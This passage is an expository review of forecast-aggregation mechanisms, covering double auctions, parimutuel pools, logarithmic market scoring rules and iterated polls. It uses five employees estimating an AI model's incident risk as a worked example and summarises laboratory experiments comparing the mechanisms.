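If people really did attribute every disagreement to evidence, there might not be a market. Suppose the fifth employee offers 30 cents for a contract, and a colleague who knows only the 5% base rate considers selling. If the buyer started from the same 5% and is trading only for profit, the buyer must have seen something alarming, so selling would be a mistake. The colleague should refuse any price that the informed buyer is happy to pay. The no-trade theorem, which Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved in 1982, generalizes this result. If traders share a prior and all understand that everyone is trading only for profit, private information alone can't lead them to trade.

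People do trade, so at least one of the conditions must fail. Traders may disagree for reasons other than evidence, want insurance, or enjoy betting. In the model in Ottaviani and Sørensen (2010), *Noise, Information, and the Favorite-Longshot Bias in Parimutuel Predictions*, each potential bettor gets a fixed amount of pleasure from placing a bet. If the pleasure is worth no more than the organiser's cut, nobody bets. If it is worth a little more, those with strong beliefs bet and those in the middle stay out.

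So a company that wants a risk estimate from a market needs some traders who are overconfident or trade for fun, and their beliefs affect the price along with everyone else's. Otherwise, the company has to subsidize trading, as the sponsor of a market scoring rule does.

### The same five people in a betting pool

If a fraction *p* of the money in a parimutuel pool is on "incident", a winning dollar returns 1/*p* on "incident" and 1/(1 − *p*) on "no incident". A risk-neutral bettor with belief *p*ᵢ compares the expected returns, *p*ᵢ/*p* and (1 − *p*ᵢ)/(1 − *p*), and backs "incident" if *p*ᵢ is greater than *p*. The fraction on "incident" is therefore the share of the money held by people whose belief exceeds that fraction, as in the double auction. The fifth employee puts $100 on "incident" and the other four put $400 on "no incident", so 20% of the pool is on "incident". Edmund Eisenberg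 and David Gale analysed pools of bettors with different beliefs in 1959, and Manski attributes the condition for a two-horse race to Mukhtar Ali (1977).

Bettors with logarithmic utility who have to put their whole stake into the pool do best to split it in proportion to their beliefs, so the fifth employee puts $60 on "incident" and $40 on "no incident". The five employees put $2, $5, $5, $10 and $60 on "incident", which is $82 out of $500, or 16.4%. A proportional split is best whatever the final odds are, as long as each bettor's own money hardly changes them.

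With only five people in the pool, one person's bet changes the odds. Suppose the other four have bet a total of $400 on "no incident", and the fifth employee, the most worried, thinks an incident has a 60% chance. If an incident happens, the fifth employee wins the whole $400 whether they bet $1 or $100. Betting $100 has an expected profit of 0.6 × $400 − 0.4 × $100 = $200, and betting $1 has an expected profit of $239.60. An employee maximizing expected profit would therefore bet $1, and the pool would show a probability of one in 401, or 0.25%.

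### Waiting until the last minute

A trader who buys at 20 cents in a double auction has locked in that price, but in a pool, later bets change what earlier ones pay. Suppose the fifth employee bets $100 on "incident" early on, and a colleague who had meant to bet $100 against it sees this and bets on "incident" too. The pool is still $500, but each dollar on "incident" now returns $2.50 instead of $5. The fifth employee would have done better to wait until just before betting closed, when nobody had time to react.

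*The Timing of Parimutuel Bets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) works out when bettors wait and when they bet early. If bettors have private information and are too small to affect the odds, they all bet at the last moment, so none of them learns anything from the others. If a few large bettors share the same information, they have no reason to hide it, and each wants to bet before the others worsen the odds, so nearly all of them bet as soon as the pool opens. Racetracks have both early and late bets, and the late ones tend to be better informed. In one dataset, about half of the money arrived in the last three minutes. On an exchange with continuous trading, by contrast, every purchase immediately raises the price for the next buyer, so competing traders with good information tend to use it quickly.

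A company that runs a pool should therefore give little weight to the odds displayed before it closes. Even the final odds may leave out some information. Hanyu, Ishii and colleagues (2025), in *Are Final Market Prices Sufficient for Information Aggregation?*, compared racehorses that had reached similar final odds in different ways, and found that bets on horses whose odds had shortened in the last five minutes earned more. The final odds did not fully reflect the favourable information in those late bets.

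### Long shots

Since the 1940s, researchers have found that horses with long odds win less often than their odds imply, while favourites win more often. They call this the favourite-longshot bias. If it also applied to a company's pool, the odds would overstate the risk of unlikely incidents.

One explanation is difference of opinion, as in the example, where risk-neutral bettors put the pool at 20% when their average belief is 16.4%. *Surprised by the Parimutuel Odds?* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2008) gives another that doesn't require bettors to disagree. People bet without knowing the final odds. If the pool closes with most of the money on one horse, this shows that many people had separate reasons to back it. Anyone who could bet again would back it more heavily, but the pool is closed, so the odds on the favourite stay too long and those on the others too short. The bias would disappear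 if bettors could revise their bets after seeing the final odds, as they can in a rational expectations equilibrium.

The size and even the direction of the bias depend on how much the bettors know between them. In an example from their 2010 paper, two outcomes start out equally likely, and each bettor has a two-thirds chance of backing the right one. Suppose the first outcome gets one more bet than the second. All the other bets cancel out, so the true probability of the first outcome is 2/3, however many people have bet. Its share of the bets is 100% if there is one bettor, 67% if there are three and 50.5% if there are 101. The odds are therefore too extreme with one bettor, correct with three and not extreme enough with more than three.

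Parimutuel odds overstate the chances of long shots when there are many bettors or when bettors are well informed, and understate them when bettors have little information. In a lottery, the extreme case of little information, the number that attracts the most bets is no likelier to win than any other. If five people place equal bets on an event that starts at even odds, and only one of them backs it, the pool implies a 20% chance. The true probability is 11% if each bettor is right two times in three, and 47% if each is right 51% of the time. A manager who sees 20% needs some idea of how much the staff know to decide whether to adjust it up or down.

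### Counting dollars instead of people

A poll normally gives each person one vote, whereas these markets weight traders' beliefs by their budgets. Manski points out that when budgets and beliefs are related, his formula still holds if one replaces the population of traders with the population of dollars. One rich trader can therefore outweigh everyone else.

He and Treich show that with logarithmic utility, the price equals the unweighted average belief plus the covariance between belief and wealth, divided by average wealth. If the fifth employee is an executive with $400 to bet and the others still have $100 each, the price rises from 16.4 to 32.8 cents. If the fifth employee is an intern with $25, it falls to 8.7 cents and the company ships the model. Giving everyone the same stake removes the effect of unequal wealth, but bold traders still influence the price more than timid ones with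 the same money.

People who don't trade have no weight in the price. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) describes the price as a financially weighted average belief, and reports that traders in political markets differ greatly from the voters they come from on every characteristic it examines. If the fifth employee in the company doesn't trade because they find it distasteful to make money from an accident, the price with logarithmic utility is 5.5 cents. If instead the three in the middle don't bother to trade, leaving only the employees at 2% and 60%, it is 31 cents.

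Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggest that a wealth-weighted average of beliefs may predict better than a plain one if people who judge well become richer over time. With logarithmic utility, a trader's money is multiplied by the probability they gave the actual outcome, divided by the market's probability for it. Suppose the five employees had bet on two earlier releases, with the same beliefs each time, and the company had released both models regardless. If neither model caused an incident, the fifth employee's $100 would have shrunk to $48 after the first release and $21 after the second, while the others would have between $108 and $129 each. The same five beliefs would then produce a price of 7.7 cents for the third model instead of 16.4.

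Bayes' rule would shift the weights in the same way if the question were whose forecasts to trust. Gamblers call the strategy Kelly betting. *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, by Kets, Pennock and colleagues, studies it among other strategies in markets where people bet repeatedly on the same kind of event. The weights shift far more sharply when traders are risk-neutral, because they bet everything each time. With that strategy, the fifth employee would have gone broke after the first release and had no influence on any later price.

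*Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026) is more pessimistic about wealth as a measure of judgment. It describes work by Bouchaud and Farmer in which people who never come to agree keep trading indefinitely. Bold, lucky bets make a few of them very rich for a time, and the wealth-weighted average of their beliefs moves far from the unweighted average. Two releases without a problem are weak evidence in any case, since a 10% risk fails to occur twice in a row 81% of the time. If the fifth employee has now seen the third model fail a safety test, that employee has $21 to bet as a signal to the others.

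## Theory: what a market scoring rule's price represents

A double auction can miss evidence that only the fifth employee has, because the no-trade theorem implies that colleagues who know nothing about the risk should refuse to trade. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson 2003) discusses a similar case. A scoring rule would avoid this problem because the company could pay the fifth employee for a forecast. But if it paid all five, it would have five forecasts to combine.

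Hanson's solution is to have everyone take turns using one scoring rule. Each person is paid only for improving on the number they replace. They can't alter that number, so they do best on average by reporting what they believe, as with an ordinary scoring rule. The fifth employee can now profit from the evidence even if nobody else wants to bet.

### The logarithmic rule in full

The same rule can also work as a shop that sells contracts. Agrawal, Delage and colleagues (2009), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Pari-Mutuel Information Market Design*, give the formulas. Let *q*₁ be the number of "incident" contracts that traders hold and *q*₂ the number of "no incident" contracts. Each pays $1 if it turns out to be right. The market maker keeps a running total,

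*C* = *b* ln(e^(*q*₁/*b*) + e^(*q*₂/*b*)),

and charges for each order whatever the order adds to *C*. The price of a tiny slice of an "incident" contract is

*p* = e^(*q*₁/*b*) / (e^(*q*₁/*b*) + e^(*q*₂/*b*)).

Suppose *b* is $10 and nobody has traded yet, so *C* is 10 ln 2 = $6.93 and the price is 50 cents. The fifth employee, who believes 60%, buys until the price is 60 cents. That takes 10 ln(0.6/0.4) = 4.05 contracts and raises *C* to $9.16, so the order costs $2.23, or about 55 cents per contract. If there is an incident, the contracts pay $4.05 and the employee makes $1.82. If there isn't, the employee loses $2.23. The logarithmic score gives the same gain and loss for moving a forecast from 50% to 60%. Given the employee's belief, the expected profit is 20 cents.

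The employee pays 50 cents for the first slice, 60 cents for the last, and prices in between for the rest. Agrawal and colleagues show that this way of charging makes it most profitable for the employee to trade until the price matches their true belief. If the market maker charged the final price for the whole order, the employee would do better to buy only about two contracts and leave the price at 55 cents.

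The company's total loss is *b* times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the final and opening probabilities of the outcome that occurred. Since the final probability can't exceed 100%, the company can lose at most *b* ln 2 from a 50% start, or $6.93 here. If it opens the market at 5%, it can lose $29.96 if there is an incident but only 51 cents if there isn't. A company that believes the risk is 5% expects to lose no more than about $2. This is why Hanson advises sponsors to open the market at their own belief.

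Among market scoring rules, the logarithmic one has an advantage when a risk has several steps. An employee can bet that an incident will follow if a safeguard fails, and Hanson (2007) proves that with the logarithmic rule such a bet leaves the market's probability that the safeguard fails unchanged. With three or more outcomes, no other rule has this property. One market can cover every combination of steps, and its probabilities are always consistent with each other. It therefore avoids the mismatch in polls, where averaging two analysts' estimates for each step turned an 8% risk into 20%. It also costs the sponsor no more than separate markets on each step with the same *b*, although computing its probabilities becomes hard when there are many steps.

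### Whoever trades last

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) explains that a risk-neutral trader who thinks only about the current trade moves the price exactly to their own belief. If the five employees each trade this way once, without learning from the price, the final price is the last trader's belief, which could be as low as 2% or as high as 60%. The company holds the model back if the fifth employee trades last and ships it otherwise. Letting them trade again doesn't help because, as Yu and colleagues point out, the price keeps jumping from one belief to the next and never settles.

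The result is much better if the employees learn from the price. If the company opens the market at the 5% base rate and everyone knows that the others have separate evidence, each employee adds their own evidence to what the price already reflects. The market then ends at 55% regardless of the order of trading, as with multiplicative pooling. The price is still the last trader's belief, but that belief now includes everyone's evidence. As in a double auction, this fails if the fifth employee is just a pessimist.

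### Cautious traders and the opening price

Most people won't bet without limit on their own opinion. As in the double auction, suppose that the employees have exponential utility, which economists also call constant absolute risk aversion. Each trades with the market maker as often as they like. Yu and colleagues prove that the price settles at an average of the log-odds of the traders' beliefs and of the opening price. If all *n* traders are equally cautious, then

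log-odds of final price = (sum of traders' log-odds + *k* × log-odds of opening price)/(*n* + *k*),

where *k* is *b* times the traders' risk aversion. The opening price therefore counts as *k* extra people. If *k* is 1 and the market opens at 50%, whose log-odds are zero, the result is −11.57/6 = −1.93, or 12.7%. As *b* shrinks, *k* goes to zero and the price falls towards 9.0%, the log-odds average of the five answers in a poll.

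*Market Scoring Rules Act as Opinion Pools for Risk-Averse Agents* (Chakraborty and Das, 2015) also obtains a logarithmic pool for traders of this type, and a linear pool for an unusual type with a limited budget. *Multi-period Trading Prediction Markets with Connections to Machine Learning* (2014) describes the same pull towards the opening price in a market with ten artificial traders, each with five private observations.

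Suppose each employee would just barely be willing to accept a coin flip that wins $10 or loses $5. Their risk aversion is then about 1/10 per dollar, so *k* is about *b* divided by $10.

| *b* | Sponsor's largest loss from a 50% start | Final price if the market opens at 50% | Final price if the market opens at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.69 | 9.4% | 8.9% |
| $10 | $6.93 | 12.7% | 8.2% |
| $50 | $34.66 | 23.9% | 6.7% |

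With a 50% start, any *b* above about $2.70 puts the price over the company's 10% limit. A larger subsidy would therefore stop the release even though nobody's opinion about the model has changed. Whoever sets *b* needs to weigh this against the fact that a larger subsidy gives people more reason to trade. Opening the market at 5% removes the problem here, but only because the company has put its own view into the group's number. If that view is too optimistic, a large *b* makes the price too optimistic as well.

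The order of trading doesn't affect the final price if everyone keeps coming back until they no longer want to trade, but it matters a lot if the market closes early. When *k* is 1, a trader's first trade moves the price halfway, in log-odds, from its current level to the trader's belief, so the fifth employee would move it from 50% to 55% rather than to 60%. If each employee trades once, the price ends at 26.5% when they trade from least to most worried and at 4.0% in the opposite order.

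When traders become bolder as they get richer, the order in which they trade can affect the price even in the long run. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, with two traders and three outcomes, the first outcome's price ends at 44.5% or 48.0% depending on who trades first. They prove that such differences fade when many traders with randomly drawn beliefs and wealth trade in random order, but a company with five forecasters can't rely on that result.

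### Does a budget limit produce the median?

Yu and colleagues also cite a 2017 paper by Arthur Carvalho that, according to their summary, shows that risk-neutral traders with limited budgets bring the price of a yes/no contract to the median belief. For the five employees, that would be 5%. Whether this result holds depends on exactly what is limited.

The price settles near the median belief, 5%, if each employee may buy or sell only one contract per turn and everyone keeps returning. While the price is above 5%, at least three of the five want to sell. If it drops below 5%, at least four want to buy. With *b* at $10 and a 50% start, the price reaches 5% after about 15 rounds and hovers there as long as everyone has money. Selling a contract at 5 cents risks 95 cents, while buying one risks only 5 cents. After about 150 rounds, the three employees who believe 5% or less would have committed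 their whole $100 each, and the price would start to rise.

A limit on money alone doesn't make the price equal the median belief. Devanur, Dudík and colleagues (2015), in *Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets*, prove that under a generalized logarithmic rule, traders with the same beliefs and separate budgets move the price as far as one trader with all their money. If the three least worried employees can lose $2 each, they can push the price from 50% to 27%, and so could one person with $6. Unlike the median, the price doesn't depend on how many people hold the $6. If everyone can risk $100, nobody's budget restricts their first trade, so the price after one round is again the last trader's belief. The company can therefore expect a price of 5% if it limits the number of contracts per turn, but limited budgets alone don't justify that expectation.

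### When it pays to mislead

People who can trade more than once may have a reason to bluff. In *Gaming Prediction Markets*, Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010) define bluffing as betting against one's own information to deceive later traders and then profiting from their mistakes. They assume that traders are risk-neutral, share a prior and reason correctly about one another.

For example, suppose an incident will happen if and only if the model has a dangerous skill and its safeguard fails. Each is 50% likely, independently of the other, so the market opens at 25%. Alice knows whether the model has the skill, and Bob knows whether the safeguard fails. They trade in the order Alice, Bob, Alice, with *b* at $10.

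Suppose Alice knows that the model lacks the skill, so there can't be an incident. If she is honest, she pushes the price to zero and makes $2.88. Instead, she could buy until the price is 50%, as if she knew that the model had the skill. If Bob trusts her and knows that the safeguard fails, he concludes that an incident is certain and pushes the price to, say, 99%. Alice then sells until the price is zero. She loses $4.05 on her first trade and makes $46.05 on her second, mostly at Bob's expense. If the safeguard works, Bob pushes the price to zero and Alice loses the $4.05. The two cases are equally likely, so she makes $18.97 on average by bluffing.

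If Bob expects Alice to lie, he won't trust her, and he'll learn less from her honest trades too. Even without lying, Alice does better by letting Bob trade first. She makes $3.47 on average if she always does this, against $2.16 if she always starts with an honest trade, because her information is worth more once she knows his.

Chen and colleagues prove that honest trading is not an equilibrium in general when traders' pieces of information are independent and together determine the outcome, as votes determine an election. They also prove that honest trading is the only equilibrium when the truth is already fixed and each person has a separate clue to it. Their example is a batch of products made from either good or bad materials. In the first month, 1% of the products break if the materials are good and 10% if they are bad, and each customer knows only whether their own product broke.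 Because the clues are about the same fact, a customer who waits to trade loses part of the profit to other people's trades.

A company's staff could have either kind of information. Five people who each ran a different test for the same flaw are like the customers, while five who are each responsible for a different safeguard are more like the voters, so the company has more reason to worry about bluffing. To discourage it, Chen and colleagues propose paying less for later trades. In the example, Alice earns less by bluffing than by trading honestly if her second trade pays under about 30% of the normal rate. They show that with a discount, the price converges to what the traders would believe if they pooled their information.

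### When the truth comes out anyway

Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, studies risk-neutral traders who take turns trading indefinitely and may bluff as much as they like. He finds that whether the price ends up reflecting all their information depends on the contract. He calls a contract separable if, whenever the group is unsure what it is worth, at least one trader could have private information that makes their estimate differ from the price. If the contract is separable, the price converges in every equilibrium to the value the traders would agree on if they pooled their information, so bluffing may delay that outcome but can't prevent it. If the contract isn't separable, the price may fail to converge to that value from some starting beliefs.

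In his proof, which doesn't require traders to be honest, Ostrovsky imagines an outsider who watches every trade and updates their beliefs about what the traders know. These beliefs must eventually settle. If they settled while the contract's value was still in doubt, some trader could expect a profit from correcting the price at every late turn but would be failing to take it, which contradicts the assumption that traders maximise profit.

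A contract that pays in exactly one combination of facts is always separable. Alice and Bob's contract pays only if the model has the skill and the safeguard fails, so the price would eventually reflect their combined information. Suppose instead that an incident happens exactly when the model and its safeguard come from different versions of the software. Alice knows the model's version and Bob knows the safeguard's. Each version is independently equally likely to be old or new, so Alice and Bob each think there is a 50% chance of a mismatch, whichever version they see. Neither has any reason to move the price from 50%, although together they know for certain whether there will be an incident. Ostrovsky uses an example with the same structure, from a 1982 paper by John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis.

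The company could fix this by adding a contract on which version the model has. Alice would trade on it, and Bob could then work out the answer. *Designing Informative Securities* (Chen, Ruberry and Vaughan, 2012) shows more generally that an organiser may have to let people bet on things it has no direct interest in to learn what they know about the question that matters.

Ostrovsky's theorem describes what happens in the limit as trading rounds continue, but a company's market may close after a few. It also describes what must hold in any equilibrium without proving that one exists, a question Ostrovsky left open for market scoring rules without discounting. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024), in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, add that a small change in what traders privately know can make a separable contract non-separable. However, if traders can buy more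 information cheaply enough, nearly all contracts aggregate traders' information.

Another problem arises when traders don't have one probability in mind. For a rare incident with no track record, for example, an honest employee may have only a range. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) show that separable contracts can fail if some traders have imprecise beliefs and are averse to ambiguity. Someone who thinks the risk is between 1% and 20% and judges each bet by its worst case won't trade at any price within that range, because buying would lose money on average if the risk is 1%, and selling would if it is 20%. If this is true of every trader, the market stays at its opening price.

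### The five employees under every mechanism

The table below gives the group's probability under each mechanism described so far, assuming that the employees assign probabilities of 2%, 5%, 5%, 10% and 60%, have equal stakes and don't learn from one another. The figures for the double auction and the parimutuel pool also depend on the assumption that employees ignore their own effect on the price.

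| Group's probability | Mechanism and type of trader | Over the 10% limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | Poll, mean recalibrated with *a* = 2 | No |
| 5% | Poll, median | No |
| 9.0% | Poll, log-odds average; double auction, exponential utility | No |
| 12.7% | Market scoring rule, exponential utility, *k* = 1, opening price of 50% | Yes |
| 16.4% | Poll, mean; double auction or parimutuel pool, logarithmic utility | Yes |
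| 20% | Double auction or parimutuel pool, risk-neutral traders | Yes |
| 2% to 60% | Market scoring rule, risk-neutral traders who each trade once | Only if the fifth employee trades last |

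## Laboratory tests that compare the designs directly

The company can't learn from its own experience which mechanism to trust. If it releases the model and nothing goes wrong, that outcome is consistent with both the recalibrated poll's 3.7% and the double auction's 20%. Even with a long record of real forecasts, nobody knows what the forecasters knew between them, so a bad forecast could be due to the mechanism or to a lack of useful evidence.

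In a laboratory test, the experimenter gives each participant a few clues. Because the experimenter knows all the clues, they can use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability the group would reach if it pooled them. A mechanism's error is the distance between its estimate and that probability. If the pooled evidence supports 36%, a price of 36% is correct whether or not the event happens.

### Three students and a hidden coin

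Healy and colleagues, who designed the five-round poll with equal pay for everyone, ran all four mechanisms on the same problems. The figures below are from their April 2008 presentation. The finished article, *Prediction Markets* (Healy, Linardi and colleagues, 2010), has the same main conclusion, that an iterated poll outperforms a double auction when information is complex and there are few traders.

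The simpler problem has two coins. Coin X lands heads 20% of the time and coin Y 40%. The experimenter secretly picks one at random, and each of three participants privately sees two, three or four flips of it. The group then estimates the probability that the coin lands heads. Before anyone has seen a flip, that probability is 30%.

Each head doubles the odds that the coin is Y, and each tail cuts them by a quarter. Suppose one participant sees three heads and a tail, another sees two tails, and the third sees two tails and a head. On their own evidence, they should answer 37%, 27% and 31%. Together they have seen four heads and five tails, which supports 36%. The mean of their answers is 32%, because averaging the answers doesn't combine the separate evidence behind them.

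As the coin must be X or Y, the correct answer always lies between 20% and 40%. This lets the experimenters identify two kinds of failure as well as measure the error. One is a mirage, in which the group's number moves in the wrong direction from its starting point. If these three participants ended up at 25%, an observer would wrongly think that the flips pointed to X. The other, which Healy and colleagues call confusion, is a number that no set of flips could justify, such as 45%.

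The harder problem has eight possible outcomes. Healy (2008), in *Behavioral Mechanism Design*, uses baseball to show how it differs from a simple one. A game between the Rays and the Red Sox has two possible outcomes. Predicting the winners of both league championships and then the World Series involves eight, and the answers depend on each other. In the experiment, participants watch three coins without knowing which is which. One lands heads 20% of the time and the other two 40%. One of those two matches the first coin on two tosses out of three, while the other is independent of it. Participants see three, five or seven sets of tosses, and have to work out how often each coin lands heads and which coins tend to match. A company also has eight combinations to consider if it wants to know whether a model has a dangerous skill, whether its safeguard will fail and whether anyone will notice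 in time.

The participants were Caltech undergraduates who had no experience with the mechanisms and earned about $35 each. They stayed in the same group of three throughout. Some groups used the double auction and the poll for eight periods each, and others did the same with the scoring rule and the parimutuel pool. Within each pair of mechanisms, half of the groups started with one and half with the other. This produced 32 periods per mechanism on each problem.

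### What happened when the problem got harder

The errors in the table are average distances from the full-information answer, so zero would be perfect. They can be compared across mechanisms on the same problem, but not between the two problems. The mirage columns include only periods in which people traded.

| Mechanism | Error, two outcomes | Error, eight outcomes | Mirages, two outcomes | Mirages, eight outcomes |
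|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated poll | 0.266 | 0.418 | 12 of 32 | 3 of 32 |
| Market scoring rule | 0.419 | 0.527 | 14 of 31 | 7 of 32 |
| Parimutuel pool | 0.295 | 0.605 | 10 of 28 | 7 of 23 |
| Double auction | 0.262 | 0.696 | 13 of 32 | 13 of 32 |

With two outcomes, the double auction and the poll performed almost equally well, and the scoring rule performed worst. None of the differences was statistically significant at the 5% level, although those between the scoring rule and the other two came close (p = 0.09 and 0.10).

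With eight outcomes, the double auction went from first to last. The poll was clearly better than the double auction (p < 0.001) and the parimutuel pool (p = 0.001). It also had a lower average error than the scoring rule, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.32). The scoring rule also beat the double auction (p = 0.002).

The double auction looks even worse when judged by whether it moved probabilities in the right direction. In the harder problem, the tosses should move six of the eight probabilities up or down from their starting values. On average, the double auction moved 3.03 of the six in the right direction, about what random guessing would achieve, while the poll moved 3.97.

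All four mechanisms did badly when Healy and colleagues compared them with the correct starting probabilities, which a participant could calculate from the rules without looking at the tosses. With two outcomes, the mechanisms beat this benchmark in 36% to 41% of periods. With eight, the poll beat it in 31% of periods, the scoring rule in 25%, the parimutuel pool in 4%, and the double auction in none. The poll did best, but all four usually did worse than a forecast that ignored the tosses. A company that knows how often comparable releases have caused severe incidents should therefore report that base rate alongside its staff's forecast, although few companies have a base rate as reliable as one calculated from the rules of a coin game.

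The poll's one apparent weakness was confusion on the simpler problem. It gave a number outside the possible range in 11 of 32 periods, more often than any other mechanism, but the average overshoot was only 0.005, compared with 0.034 for the scoring rule. On the harder problem, every mechanism produced confused results in every period, meaning that no group arrived at eight probabilities that any set of tosses could have justified.

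### Why the poll did better

Healy and colleagues offered four explanations in their presentation. The first is that everybody in the poll earns the same amount, so nobody gains by misleading the others. They counted participants who moved away from the correct answer and later moved towards it, as a bluffer would. There were 14 in the double auction, 12 in the parimutuel pool, five with the scoring rule and three in the poll. Somebody who misunderstood the problem and then caught on would do the same, so the counts may include some people who were not bluffing. Five is a low count given how profitable bluffing was for Alice under the scoring rule, but bluffing may not have occurred to students who had never seen the mechanism before.

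They also pointed to subsidies as an explanation. The poll and the scoring rule were subsidized, at an average cost of 25.9 cents per person per period on the simpler problem and 35 cents on the harder one. The double auction and the pool only moved money between participants, which is the situation the no-trade theorem describes. In the pool, nobody bet at all in four of 32 periods with two outcomes and nine of 32 with eight. In the double auction, everyone traded in all but four of 64 periods, and in those four only one trader sat out. Reluctance to trade therefore explains much of the pool's poor performance, but it can't explain why the double auction's prices were so wrong.

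They suggested that the double auction made errors because three people had to divide their attention among eight contracts. Trades per minute fell from 5.0 on the simpler problem to 2.6 on the harder one, and 46% of the trades were in the two most active contracts, against 8% in the two least active. The double auction also had the largest errors of any mechanism on two prices that anyone could have worked out without private information. The chance of three tails is always 32%, and the chance of three heads is always about 5%, whichever coin is which.

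The evidence for this explanation is mixed. If scattered attention caused the double auction's poor performance, the auction should have done worst when trading was most concentrated or most sparse. But Healy and colleagues found that the concentration of trading, the number of trades and the volume did not predict the auction's error. Concentration did predict the error under the scoring rule, accounting for about half of the variation.

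The fourth explanation is that averaging protects a group from one bad participant. On the simpler problem, the last report in the poll was worse than average in 28 of 32 periods, but the group's final number was worse than average in only eight. Under the scoring rule, the last report is the group's number, as it was when the five employees each traded once. That number was worse than average in 18 periods.

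### How far the result carries

Each mechanism was tested for 32 periods and each group played eight, so each figure in the error columns comes from only four groups of three people. The reported p-values must treat every period as an independent observation, since comparing four groups with four others can't produce a p-value below 0.001. But periods within a group aren't independent, because a student who misunderstands the coins in the first period may still misunderstand them in the eighth. The differences are therefore less certain than the p-values suggest.

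The comparison between the poll and the double auction is the most reliable because the same groups used both. Different groups used the poll and the scoring rule, so a couple of unusually good or bad groups could account for the gap between them.

The theoretical case for the poll is also weaker than its experimental results. Healy and colleagues found many equilibria in which the five rounds reveal everything the members know, but also "babbling" equilibria in which they reveal almost nothing. If everyone expects the others' early answers to be noise, nobody has a reason to read them carefully or to make their own informative, so the expectation comes true. Paying all members the same makes it safe to answer honestly, but doesn't guarantee that they will make an effort. The three students in each group had some reason to think hard because each supplied a third of the average. In a company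 poll with 100 respondents, each would supply a hundredth and earn almost the same for a careless answer as for a careful one. Equal pay from the poll also wouldn't remove an employee's other reasons to choose a number, such as a bonus that depends on the release.

The winning poll had five rounds, showed people the group's average and paid them for accuracy. A staff survey that collects one unpaid answer from each person has little in common with it beyond asking people for probabilities. The experiment is therefore good evidence against running a double auction with a handful of people on a question with many parts, but much weaker evidence for using a simple survey.

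### Markets that cover every combination

The double auction needed a separate order book for each of the eight outcomes, and the number of outcomes doubles with every added yes/no question. Ledyard, Hanson and Ishikida (2009), in *An experimental test of combinatorial information markets*, looked for designs that can handle large numbers of outcomes. One setting had three people and three yes/no variables. The other had six people and eight variables, which have 256 combinations, or more than 40 per participant.

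The experimenters compared simple markets, each on a single variable, with two kinds of combinatorial market, in which people can bet on any combination of outcomes, such as "the safeguard fails and nobody notices". One was a call market, which collects orders and clears them all at once, so an order on one combination can trade against several orders on others. The other used an automated market maker. The experimenters also had individuals make forecasts alone under a scoring rule and combined those into a group forecast in two ways.

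This research supported a practical project, the Policy Analysis Market, which the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, funded from 2001 to 2003. The market was meant to forecast political instability in the Middle East, where trouble in one country affects the chances of trouble in its neighbors. The project shut down in August 2003. Polk, Hanson and colleagues report in *The Policy Analysis Market* that both combinatorial designs beat an ordinary market in tests at Caltech.

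This fits the eight-outcome result in the later experiment, where the scoring rule beat the double auction, though Ledyard worked on both experiments, so they aren't fully independent. The scoring rule's advantage also seems limited, because it came last on the two-outcome coin problem, where one price was enough and everyone could watch it. The scoring rule lets a single trader change many related prices at once without waiting for a partner, which helps little with a single question about one release.

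Ledyard and colleagues didn't compare the combinatorial market maker with the iterated poll that did so well in the later experiment. The individuals in their study reported alone and never saw one another's answers. An iterated poll on 256 combinations would need a form with 256 boxes. With more than a few linked questions, a poll organiser would have to ask about a small number of them and supply the rest of the structure some other way.

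### Betting pools: waiting, bluffing and stating beliefs

Healy and colleagues' parimutuel pool was often empty, and an earlier experiment had already found that pools combine information less well when the problem is harder. In *Parimutuel betting markets as information aggregation devices* (2003), Plott, Wit and Yang gave people different information, let them buy tickets on several outcomes while the pool was open, and checked which theory best predicted the odds. On the simpler of two problems, the best predictor was rational expectations, in which bettors infer what the others know. On the harder one, the odds were closer to what people would produce by betting on their private information alone. Bettors also bluffed and waited until late to bet, and both habits kept information out of the odds.

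Plott, Wit and Yang conjectured that more time and experience would bring the odds closer to rational expectations, but Healy and colleagues found no significant improvement between the first and last of their eight periods. Eight periods is little experience for a gambler, but it's more than most staff would get with a company's internal pool.

In *Information Aggregation and Beliefs in Experimental Parimutuel Betting Markets*, Koessler, Noussair and Ziegelmeyer (2007) removed the option of waiting. They recruited 176 people in Strasbourg and put the 128 who did best on a questionnaire about the rules into groups of eight. In each of 20 rounds, a computer picked one of two colours at random. Each bettor got a private clue that was right three times out of four, then had to bet one unit on a colour when their turn came. They could see earlier bets but not earlier clues.

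Even when nobody bluffs or waits, a bet can fail to reveal what the bettor knows. Suppose the first three bettors all had clues pointing to A and bet on A, and the fourth has a clue pointing to B. With three clues for A and one for B, the chance of A is 90%. At the odds after the fourth bet, a unit on A would return 1 unit if A won, since everybody would have backed A, or 0.9 on average. A unit on B would return 4 units if B won, or 0.4 on average. The fourth bettor does better with A, and would have bet on A with the opposite clue too. The fifth bettor should therefore learn nothing from this bet, but may easily count it as a fourth clue for A.

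Koessler and colleagues measured how much of the available information reached the final odds, on a scale where random betting scores 0% and a pool in which every bettor can see all earlier clues scores 100%. The score was 50% when people only bet, and 53% when a separate group watched the betting and stated probabilities. It rose to 68% when the bettors themselves had to state a probability before every bet and were paid for it under a quadratic scoring rule. All four groups in this last version scored higher than any of the other eight groups of bettors.

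Nobody else saw the stated probabilities, so the gain must have come from how stating them changed the bettors' own decisions. The bettors almost completely stopped backing the long shot against their own clue. Koessler and colleagues suggest that the question made people think about which earlier bets were informative, and by their calculations the share of bets matching that reasoning rose from 81% to 87%.

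Making people state a probability also reduced the favourite-longshot bias. By the end of every round, the pooled clues gave one colour at least a 90% chance. Yet that colour had 75% or less of the bets in 88% of the pools where people only bet, compared with 44% of the pools where they also stated probabilities.

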